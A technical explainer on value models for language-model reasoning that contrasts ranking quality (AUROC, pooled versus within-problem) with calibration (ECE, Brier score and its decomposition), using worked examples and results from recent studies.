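# Ranking Quality and Calibrated Probability in Value Models for Reasoning

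## What a value model predicts, and two ways its scores can be good

A value model for reasoning is a learned model that scores a full or partial solution to a problem by how likely it is to end in a correct answer. Developers use value models with language models that solve mathematics problems, write programs or construct formal proofs, where a machine can check whether the final result is right. The score is a single number, usually between 0 and 1, and it can be good in two ways. Scores rank solutions well if correct solutions score higher than incorrect ones. Scores are calibrated if they match how often solutions are correct, so that about 70% of the solutions with a score of 0.7 turn out correct. A value model can rank well and be poorly calibrated, or the reverse, and how much that matters depends on how the scores are used.

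The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. It samples its words partly at random, so a second run on the same problem gives a different solution and perhaps a different answer. The answer checker is the procedure that decides whether a finished solution counts as correct. It compares the final number with a known answer, runs unit tests on a program, or passes a proof to proof-checking software. A verifier is any model that scores solutions for correctness, so value models are verifiers.

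An answer checker works only when the correct answer is already known, as with training problems and old exams, and it can't grade an unfinished solution. A verifier is useful in the other cases, where it has to score a solution from only the problem and the text written so far.

### Where the training labels come from

The approach took its present form in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021). They released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a generator. They labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained a second language model, the verifier, to predict the label. On each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. This procedure, best-of-N with N = 100, raised accuracy about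 as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier that scores finished solutions and is trained on labels from the final outcome. These labels are easy to collect but slightly noisy, because the checker accepts some solutions that reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Throughout this literature, "correct" mostly means "accepted by the checker".

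The usual training loss is cross-entropy, and it explains why people read the scores as probabilities at all. Take a batch of solutions that look alike to the verifier, and let a fraction $q$ of them be correct. If the verifier gives them all the score $r$, its average loss on the batch is

$$-q\log r-(1-q)\log(1-r),$$

which is smallest at $r=q$. The loss therefore pushes each score towards a frequency. Whether a real network with limited data arrives there is another matter.

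A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake, and collected about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. Their PRM chose among 1,860 samples per problem and picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, beating both an outcome reward model (ORM) and majority voting. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had found hardly any difference in final-answer accuracy between PRMs and ORMs on the easier GSM8K problems.

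Human step labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with labels from Monte Carlo rollouts. A language model called the completer writes the rest of the solution several times from each intermediate step (eight in their experiments), and an answer checker marks the results. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They trained on the hard labels because these fit conveniently into a standard language-model pipeline. Human annotation and rollouts still supply most step labels, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), though some recent systems take them from formal tools such as the proof checkers Isabelle and Lean.

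The names ORM and PRM describe what a verifier scores but don't specify what the score estimates. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the final outcome after every step, so it estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. They trained their PRM on human labels, so it estimates whether the steps so far are free of mistakes. If the generator writes two flawless opening lines on a very hard problem, the human-labelled PRM should score them near 1, even though the chance of a correct final answer may be 5%. A PRM trained on rollout labels estimates that chance, as the ORM does, because its labels also come from final answers. Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, propose using "reward model" for estimates of the quality of a single step and "value model" for estimates of how the whole solution will turn out, but they concede that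 the literature often uses the terms interchangeably.

### Success probability depends on the generator

The quantity that a value model aims at has an exact definition. Let $x$ be a prefix, meaning a problem together with whatever part of a solution exists so far, possibly none. The success probability of $x$ under a generator $G$ is

$$V_G(x)=\Pr(G,\ \text{continuing from } x,\ \text{reaches an answer that the checker accepts}).$$

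*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition for PRM scores, but the idea is much older in reinforcement learning. There, the value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards under a given policy, which here is the generator. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the value is the probability of eventual success, as *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) explains. This probability depends on the current policy, so it changes as the policy learns.

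A partial solution's chance of success depends on the generator $G$ that continues it. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, a single attempt at a MATH problem succeeded 23% of the time with a small generator, Llama-3.2-1B, and 80% of the time with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the same problems and with the same empty prefix. A PRM whose input is only the text, with nothing about which generator will continue it, can hardly be right for both. Park and colleagues ran one widely used PRM on partial solutions from each generator and compared its scores with success rates measured by rollouts. The average gap was 0.28 for the small Llama model and 0.10 for the Qwen model, and most of the error was overestimation. Math-Shepherd's labels already depend on a particular generator, because a 7-billion-parameter completer produced them, while some of the generators under test had about 70 billion parameters.

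Two recent designs give the value model information about the generator. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) puts the generator's size and recent average success rate ("0.29" in the paper's example) in the value model's prompt and asks for some written reasoning before the estimate. The paper also reports that GPT-5, despite being strong at mathematics, was a weak value model when it had too little information about the generator. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the value model a list of past problems and whether the generator solved each one. The model uses this list to predict the generator's success on a new problem before any solution exists, and switching to a new generator requires a new list but no retraining.

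A finished solution has nothing left to generate, so its success probability is 1 if the checker would accept the answer and 0 if it would reject it. A score of 0.7 on a finished solution can then be a probability only in the sense that about 70% of the finished solutions with that score are correct.

### Ranking and calibration

Ranking quality has a standard measure. Choose a threshold, accept every solution whose score reaches it, and record the true positive rate (the share of correct solutions accepted) and the false positive rate (the share of incorrect solutions accepted). Lower the threshold step by step and plot the first rate against the second. The result is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The area has a simple reading as a probability over pairs, which Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, restate. Draw one correct and one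 incorrect solution at random, and call their scores $S^+$ and $S^-$. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(S^+=S^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct solution scores higher than every incorrect one, and random scoring gives 0.5. Pooled AUROC compares solutions that may come from different problems, while within-problem AUROC compares only solutions to the same problem.

Calibration is a statement about a conditional expectation. Let $Y$ be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if not, and let $S$ be its score. The scores are calibrated if

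$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]=s\quad\text{for every score } s \text{ that occurs.}$$

For a partial solution, $Y$ records whether the generator's continuation ends correctly. The Brier score and the expected calibration error are common single-number summaries of departures from this equation.

Suppose four finished solutions have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, and those at 0.9 and 0.4 are correct. There are four ways to pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. The correct solution scores higher in three of these pairs and lower in the pair with scores of 0.4 and 0.8, so the AUROC is 0.75. The ROC curve gives the same figure. Its height is ½ while the false positive rate runs from 0 to ½, and 1 from there on, so the area under it is ¼ + ½ = 0.75.

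Dividing every score by ten preserves the ranking but not the calibration. The four solutions now score 0.09, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The same three pairs are in order, and the ROC curve is unchanged because the thresholds shrink along with the scores. Four solutions are too few to show the effect on calibration, since each is either right or wrong. But if the original scores were calibrated over a large collection, 90% of the solutions at 0.9 were correct. Those solutions now score 0.09, and 90% of them are still correct. A user who read the new scores as probabilities would expect 0.23 correct answers among our four, compared with 2.3 under the old scores and an actual count of 2.

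Dividing scores by ten is a strictly increasing transformation, meaning that it never swaps or merges two scores. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that no such transformation changes the AUROC, so AUROC carries no information about calibration. Math-Shepherd's hard labels unintentionally apply a transformation of this type. If a prefix has success probability $p$, and the eight rollouts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^8$. A PRM that predicted these labels perfectly would give 0.57 to a prefix whose success probability is 0.1 and 0.94 to one at 0.3, which is the right order but far from the true probabilities.

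Measured results also show that a method can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods of predicting whether a 1.5-billion-parameter generator will solve a problem. A nearest-neighbour method and a conventional value model ranked about equally well within groups, with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.84, but their squared calibration errors were 0.40 and 0.11. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues was the best ranker in their comparison, yet it leaned slightly towards positive labels. When they used it to produce yes-or-no labels for training smaller models, they compensated by counting a step as wrong if the PRM gave "negative" a probability above 20%.

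The converse failure is just as possible. A verifier that gives every solution the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated, and it ranks nothing.

### Comparable scores

We call scores comparable if a higher score means a higher probability of success, even across problems and across partial solutions of different depths. The scores need not be probabilities themselves. Comparability, which is our term because the property has no settled name, is stronger than good ranking within a problem and weaker than calibration.

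Dividing every score by ten keeps scores comparable across problems, but dividing only one problem's scores does not. Suppose a verifier's scores are calibrated on problem A but are a tenth of what they should be on problem B. The order within each problem is unaffected, but a solution to B with a 90% chance of being correct scores 0.09 and ranks below a solution to A that scores 0.2 and has a 20% chance. Differences in the number of steps can also make scores less comparable. When Lightman and colleagues multiply step probabilities, each added step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, and they note a slight bias against solutions with more steps.

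Training on pairs from within one group cannot correct a constant shift in that group's scores, because adding the same constant to every raw score leaves the differences between them, and so the loss, unchanged. Zhang and colleagues prove this for their ranking loss, where a group consists of problems attempted by the same generator. They add a cross-entropy term to the loss because they also want calibrated probabilities.

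If scores are comparable, in effect a single rising curve converts them into success frequencies for every problem and every depth. If that curve is also the diagonal, the scores equal the success frequencies everywhere. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition, because the equation above averages over the whole collection. For example, the solutions scored 0.7 could be split equally between algebra and geometry, with 90% of the algebra solutions and 50% of the geometry solutions being right. The scores would then be calibrated over the collection but not comparable between the two subjects.

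The scores have several uses. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring of many solutions to the same problem. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that agree on a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Tree search uses the scores to decide which partial solutions the generator extends and which it drops. A system can also use them to decide how many solutions to sample for a given problem, or to stop sampling early. It can also abstain, returning no answer, when the best score is too low.

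## Measuring calibration, and what a low calibration error leaves out

Measuring calibration requires a set of scored solutions, each with a label. The answer checker labels a finished solution 1 or 0 in a single pass. For a prefix, the label is the fraction of $K$ rollouts that succeed, which estimates its success probability. The rollouts should come from the generator that the value model will be used with.

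Park and colleagues built such a collection from 500 MATH training problems. The generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, then eight continuations from every intermediate step. If solutions average ten steps, that makes 320,000 continuations. Labeling every token (a word or piece of a word) requires generating far more text. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) estimates that labeling a solution of $T$ tokens with $K$ continuations per token takes about $KT^2/2$ generated tokens, which is 4 million when $K = 8$ and $T = 1{,}000$.

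### Noise in the rollout labels

If a prefix has success probability $p$, the fraction of successes $\hat p$ observed over $K$ independent rollouts has variance $p(1-p)/K$. At $p=0.5$ the standard error is 0.18 with 8 rollouts, 0.125 with 16 and 0.07 with 50. Even with the 50 rollouts used in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), $\hat p$ has to reach 0.64 before the lower end of a 95% confidence interval passes 0.5.

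Small probabilities are especially hard to estimate. A prefix with a success probability of 0.1 produces no successes in eight rollouts 43% of the time, so a label of 0 doesn't show that the prefix has no chance of success. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) uses at most 16 rollouts per prefix and sets its threshold for a low success rate at 0.1, so one success in 16 rollouts, a rate of 0.0625, still counts as low.

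The same noise affects training. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, argue that a PRM trained to reproduce the observed fraction of successful rollouts may overfit to chance. Their PRM predicts a distribution over the success probability, and its loss measures how well that distribution explains the number of successes in 16 rollouts. In best-of-16 selection, it beat a standard PRM by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points across four benchmarks, depending on the underlying model.

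### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram groups solutions into bins by score, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin. The horizontal axis shows the bin's average score, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of its solutions that are correct. For prefixes, the vertical axis shows the average rollout success rate instead. Calibrated scores give points near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

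The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ solutions, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average score and $\text{acc}_m$ is the fraction that are correct. Suppose 60 solutions have an average score of 0.9 and 42 of them are correct, while another 40 average 0.3 and 12 are correct. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12.

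ECE depends on how the solutions are binned. *Re-Examining Calibration* (Si, Min and colleagues, 2022) points out that a wide bin can contain some solutions whose scores are too high and others whose scores are too low, so the errors cancel. When a bin holds few solutions, chance alone makes the observed success fraction differ from the true rate. With 13 solutions and a true success rate of 0.7, the difference is about 0.1 on average. These differences can't cancel between bins because ECE adds up absolute values.

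Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 predictions and 15 equal-width bins, then the most popular choice, the ECE was well above its true value of zero. They found that bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates. Si and colleagues saw little difference between the two kinds of bin on question answering, so the size of the benefit seems to vary with the data. An ECE is hard to interpret without the sample size and the number of bins.

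ECE can also be zero for a model that doesn't rank solutions at all, and more data or better bins don't fix this. If the model gives every solution a score equal to the base rate (the overall fraction of correct solutions), all the solutions fall into one bin, where the average score equals the fraction correct. Martin-Maroto and colleagues note that this holds for any number of bins. They also show that a low ECE can hide an extreme error, since one wrong solution with a score of 0.999 among 1,000 solutions adds at most about 0.001 to the ECE.

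Real calibration methods can push scores towards a single value. Si and colleagues applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by the same number before turning them into probabilities, to two question-answering systems. On the HotpotQA dataset, this cut the ECE by more than two-thirds in both systems. In the case they plot, the rescaled scores all lay between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together.

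"Re-Examining Calibration: The Case of Question Answering" proposes replacing ECE with MacroCE, which averages the absolute error separately over correct and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two averages. But MacroCE is a poor measure of calibration because it can favour an overconfident score over a calibrated one. Suppose half of all answers are correct, so that MacroCE weights every answer equally, and the value model gives the same score to every answer in a group because it can't tell them apart. If 70% of the group is correct, raising the score reduces the error on 70% of the answers and increases it by the same amount on the other 30%. MacroCE is therefore lowest when the score is 1, although the calibrated score is 0.7.

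### The Brier score and its three parts

Squaring the error avoids that problem. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and label,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-y_i)^2,$$

and it needs no bins. Lower is better. As with the cross-entropy loss, the average for a group of solutions that share a score is smallest when that score equals the fraction correct.

Brier scores for prefixes need some care, because the noise in the labels adds to the total. Measured against a rate from $K$ rollouts, the expected squared error for a prefix is

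$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-\hat p)^2\bigr]=(s-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{K}.$$

For a prefix with $p=0.5$, a prediction of exactly 0.5 has an expected Brier score of 0.25 against a single outcome, but only about 0.03 against the average of eight rollouts. Park and colleagues use rollout rates as labels, so their Brier scores aren't comparable with those from single outcomes.

Allan Murphy showed in 1973, in work on weather forecasts, that the Brier score splits into three parts. The derivation, which *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out in full, assumes 0-or-1 labels and a finite number of distinct scores. Let a share $w_k$ of the solutions have score $s_k$, let $q_k$ be the fraction of these that are correct, and let $b=\sum_k w_kq_k$ be the base rate. The average squared error in group $k$ is

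$$q_k(1-s_k)^2+(1-q_k)s_k^2=s_k^2-2s_kq_k+q_k=(s_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The term $(s_k-q_k)^2$ is the squared calibration gap. The term $q_k(1-q_k)$ remains even when the score is exactly right, because the group contains both correct and incorrect solutions. To average it over the groups, use the fact that the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance, so $\sum_k w_kq_k^2=b^2+\sum_k w_k(q_k-b)^2$. Then

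$$\sum_k w_kq_k(1-q_k)=b-\sum_k w_kq_k^2=b(1-b)-\sum_k w_k(q_k-b)^2,$$

and altogether

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(s_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-b)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability, despite its name, measures error. It is zero for calibrated scores and grows as they depart from the observed frequencies. Resolution is high when the scores sort solutions into groups with very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and can account for most of the Brier score. In experiments by Park and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.42% of its attempts at problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition. A value model that scored all of those attempts at 0 would have a Brier score of 0.0042 without having learned anything about individual solutions.

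Resolution depends on which solutions share a score but not on the score's value, because its formula contains no $s_k$. Replacing every $s$ by $1-s$ would turn an AUROC of 1 into 0 but leave resolution unchanged, and the whole penalty would fall on reliability. High resolution therefore means that the scores carry information about correctness, but a good ranking also requires higher scores to go with higher success rates.

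When scores are continuous, researchers compute the three parts from binned scores, so the identity holds only approximately. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports discrepancies of 0.001 to 0.006 with ten bins. These are small compared with most Brier scores but can be as large as the reliability term.

### Opposite strengths, similar totals

Suppose half the solutions in a collection are correct. One value model gives every solution 0.5. Another gives every correct solution 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.49.

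| | Always 0.5 | 0.51 if correct, 0.49 if incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (error) | 0 | 0.2401 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | **0.25** | **0.2401** |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

The constant model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any two solutions apart. The other model ranks perfectly, but its scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are each 0.49 away from the observed frequencies of 1 and 0. Their Brier scores differ by less than 0.01. Depending on the bins, ECE may not distinguish the models at all. With ten equal bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the ranker's two scores, and its ECE is 0.49. With 15 equal bins, both scores fall into the middle bin, where the average score and the fraction correct are both 0.5, so its ECE is zero, the same as the constant model's.

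Something close to this happens with real data. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a small classifier on the internal state of a 2-billion-parameter language model to predict whether its answers were correct. On 10,705 test answers, about 80% of them correct, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 but a Brier score of 0.16, the same as a constant score at the base rate. Its resolution lowered the Brier score by 0.064 and its reliability error raised it by 0.07, so the two almost cancelled. The confidence that the language model stated when prompted had a lower ECE than the classifier (0.07 against 0.22), but it ranked answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, so these figures are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, but the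 cancellation follows from how the Brier score is calculated and could occur on any dataset.

### Three confidence signals with similar ECE

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three ways of estimating whether a model's answer is right. For verbal confidence, the model chose one of five labels to describe how sure it was, and the researchers mapped the labels to probabilities. Sampling agreement is how closely ten sampled answers match. The internal signal comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state before it starts to answer. The probe was trained on labels that recorded whether the sampled answers disagreed, not whether they were correct. These signals aren't value models in the strict sense, but they pose the same measurement problem.

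The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. Each of the 30 combinations had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing. The preregistered prediction was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and verbal confidence the worst, but it failed. The ECEs were 0.036 for verbal confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The difference between best and worst was 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027.

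That interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the signals are equally well calibrated. Each signal was usable on a different set of questions, so the comparison reflects both the quality of the signals and the difficulty of the questions. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 842 test questions that had all three signals. These came from only 10 of the 30 combinations, and 28% of the answers were correct.

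| Signal | ECE (15 bins) | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

On matched questions, ECE ranks the signals in the opposite order from the Brier score. Sampling agreement has the worst calibration but twice the resolution of verbal confidence. Verbal confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate. In 9 of the 10 combinations, it never went above 0.5 after recalibration.

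The ratio of two is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues give no confidence interval for it, and they recalibrated the verbal scores separately for each combination of model and question set. Some combinations were much easier than others, so a signal that only reproduced each combination's average success rate would still show some resolution in the pooled data. It is unknown how much of the advantage would remain within a single combination.

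### What an improved Brier score can mean

In the matched comparison, replacing verbal confidence with sampling agreement lowers the Brier score from 0.171 to 0.147 but increases the reliability error almost fivefold. Similarly, the perfect ranker has a better Brier score than the constant model but much worse calibration. A lower Brier score alone therefore doesn't show that calibration has improved. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of the confidence that language models state in their answers to multiple-choice questions, nevertheless interprets lower Brier scores as better calibration. It also scores each model on its own answers, so models with different accuracy have different base rates and therefore different uncertainty terms.

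A lower Brier score can also come from better calibration with no gain in ranking. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) estimates the probability that a partly written mathematics solution will eventually succeed, and updates it as each new score arrives. The method lowered the Brier score in all nine reported settings, by between 0.01 and 0.18, but its AUROC was lower than the best competing method's in eight of them. The Brier comparison is with a moving average of the scores and the AUROC comparison is with the strongest competitor, so the results don't show that the updating itself damaged the ranking. They are still a reason for a paper that claims better calibration to report the reliability term or a reliability diagram next to the Brier score, and to measure ranking separately.

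## Measuring ranking: all problems together or one problem at a time

Pooled AUROC compares every correct solution in a collection with every incorrect one, whether or not they answer the same problem. Telling a correct solution from an incorrect one on the same problem requires information about the solutions themselves, but when the problems differ, knowing which one is easier often helps. In most collections, nearly all pairs contain solutions to different problems.

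### How pooled AUROC splits

Let problem $j$ have $a_j$ correct and $b_j$ incorrect solutions in the collection. The number of correct–incorrect pairs is $(\sum_j a_j)(\sum_j b_j)$, and $\sum_j a_jb_j$ of them lie within a single problem. The share of same-problem pairs is therefore

$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_j a_jb_j}{\bigl(\sum_j a_j\bigr)\bigl(\sum_j b_j\bigr)}.$$

Give each pair a credit of 1 if the correct solution scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Pooled AUROC is the average credit over all pairs. Write $A_\text{same}$ for the average over same-problem pairs and $A_\text{diff}$ for the average over different-problem pairs. Weighting each average by its share of the pairs gives

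$$\text{AUROC}_\text{pooled}=\lambda\,A_\text{same}+(1-\lambda)\,A_\text{diff}.$$

Suppose there are $n$ equally hard problems, each with $a$ correct and $b$ incorrect solutions. Then the share of correct-incorrect pairs that come from the same problem is $\lambda=nab/(na\cdot nb)=1/n$. On a benchmark of 500 such problems, this is 0.2%. Sampling more solutions per problem doesn't raise this share, because $a$ and $b$ cancel.

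If the problems differ in difficulty, the share is smaller still. Take equal numbers of solutions per problem, let $q_j$ be the fraction correct on problem $j$, and let $\bar q$ be the mean of these fractions. The mean of $q_j(1-q_j)$ is $\bar q(1-\bar q)-\text{Var}(q)$, so

$$\lambda=\frac1n\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}\right).$$

With only one solution per problem, every $q_j$ is 0 or 1, the variance equals $\bar q(1-\bar q)$, and $\lambda$ is zero. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, calls this design standard in studies that predict whether a solution will succeed. Even a high pooled AUROC from such a study includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

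### Perfect calibration and no ability to choose

Suppose a generator solves half of the problems in a collection 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A value model scores every solution with its problem's success rate, 0.95 or 0.05. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the solutions scored 0.95 are correct and 5% of those scored 0.05 are.

Suppose we draw a correct and an incorrect solution at random. The correct one comes from an easy problem with probability 0.95, and the incorrect one comes from a hard problem with probability 0.95. The correct solution therefore scores higher with probability 0.95² = 0.9025. The scores tie if both solutions come from easy problems or both from hard ones, which happens with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Counting each tie as half gives a pooled AUROC of 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95.

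Within any one problem, all the scores are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. Best-of-N with this value model amounts to picking a solution at random, so it is right 95% of the time on easy problems and 5% of the time on hard ones, the same as generating a single solution.

If the success rates are $p$ and $1-p$ instead of 0.95 and 0.05, with $p$ above ½, the same calculation gives a pooled AUROC of $p^2+p(1-p)=p$. Changing only the problems can therefore change the score: a value model that recognises difficulty perfectly and nothing else would have a pooled AUROC of 0.95 on this collection but 0.7 on one with success rates of 70% and 30%.

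Among scores that depend only on the problem, the problem's own success rate gives the highest possible pooled AUROC. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) contains a general proof. Suppose problem $k$ has $a_k$ correct and $b_k$ incorrect solutions, and problem $l$ has $a_l$ and $b_l$. Scoring $k$ higher puts $a_kb_l$ pairs in the right order, and scoring $l$ higher puts $a_lb_k$ pairs in the right order. Scoring $k$ higher is therefore better exactly when $a_k/b_k>a_l/b_l$, that is, when $k$ has the higher success rate. A researcher can use this to compute the highest pooled AUROC that difficulty alone can reach on a test set, using only the labels and no verifier.

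Pooled AUROC can also greatly understate how well a verifier selects solutions. Suppose there are 100 equally hard problems, and a verifier always scores correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem but adds a large arbitrary constant to each problem's scores. The constants determine every comparison between problems, so $A_\text{diff}$ is 0.5. With $\lambda=0.01$, the pooled AUROC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, almost the same as for random scores. Yet best-of-N with this verifier would pick a correct solution whenever there is one, because it only compares solutions to the same problem.

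### How much measured ranking is difficulty

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured $A_\text{same}$ and $A_\text{diff}$ separately for token-level certainty, which summarises how strongly a language model favours its leading candidates for the next token. They tested four certainty scores on five models' responses to AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. On average, 99.05% of the correct–incorrect pairs came from different questions. The table gives their results for the logit gap, which is the difference in raw score between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the response.

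| Model | Same-question pairs | Different-question pairs | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| **Average** | **0.583** | **0.801** | **0.799** |

Pooled AUROC is always within 0.003 of the AUROC for different-question pairs. For Gemma 4-26B, the logit gap has a pooled AUROC of 0.763, but it is no better than chance at separating the model's right and wrong responses to the same question. AUROC was higher for different-question pairs than for same-question pairs in all 60 combinations of model, question set and certainty score, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

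A score can have a high pooled AUROC without using the solution being scored. Bulut took 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and scored each one by the success rate of the other solutions to the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other solution. The pooled AUROC was 0.873. This crude measure of problem difficulty falls within the range of published probes that read a model's internal states while it reasons, which have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95.

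Bulut also rebuilt one of these published probes, which uses a model's internal state at the first four tokens of a solution. On 1,024 solutions to 128 MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter model, its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Bulut then tested the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough correct and incorrect solutions, with 256 solutions per problem. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The two figures come from different sets of solutions, but the 22 problems held 94% of all the failures, so a signal about individual attempts should matter most there. By the sixteenth token, the pooled AUROC had also dropped, to 0.586. Bulut thinks the probe detects traces of the problem statement, which fade as the model writes.

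The same pattern appears with agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyses several collections of repeated attempts at the same tasks, including one of 80,036 attempts at software tasks by three Llama-3 models. A "difficulty oracle", which ignores what happens in a run and scores it by the failure rate for its task and model, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.5. A predictor that read the first five turns of each run had a much lower pooled AUROC, 0.686, but a slightly higher within-task AUROC, 0.543.

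Their within-task comparisons also hold the model fixed, because a predictor could otherwise score higher by identifying the stronger model. In a collection with 17 models, a predictor given only the model's identity had a pooled AUROC of 0.568, and one given only the task's domain and difficulty tier had 0.826. Tasks mattered more than models there, but evaluations of value models that mix generators should still treat each generator separately.

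Evaluation choices can matter more than the choice of signal. In *Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation*, Chi (2026) tested verifiers based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Some appeared to have AUROCs above 0.80 under looser evaluation. On hard mathematics problems, when comparisons were made only within each problem, AUROCs were 0.60 to 0.75. These were only 0.00 to 0.17 higher than the AUROCs Chi obtained after shuffling the labels.

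Most of these results concern certainty scores and probes, not value models trained on complete solutions. Those models may well carry more information about individual attempts, but pooled figures alone can't show whether they do. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) trains verifiers to choose among candidate answers to one problem, but defines AUROC over predictions pooled across problems. It also reports the accuracy of the selected answers, which tests selection directly.

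### Signals that survive within a problem

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut a solution off after 75% of its tokens, had the generator write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same final answer. Correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones. The researchers used within-problem AUROC because voting compares solutions to the same problem, an argument they took from a 2025 study of confidence-weighted voting by Taubenfeld and colleagues.

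Each solution has one of two scores here, depending on whether its answer came back, so the AUROC has a simple form. If correct answers come back with probability $r_C$ and wrong ones with probability $r_W$, then

$$\text{AUROC}=r_C(1-r_W)+\tfrac12\bigl[r_Cr_W+(1-r_C)(1-r_W)\bigr]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(r_C-r_W).$$

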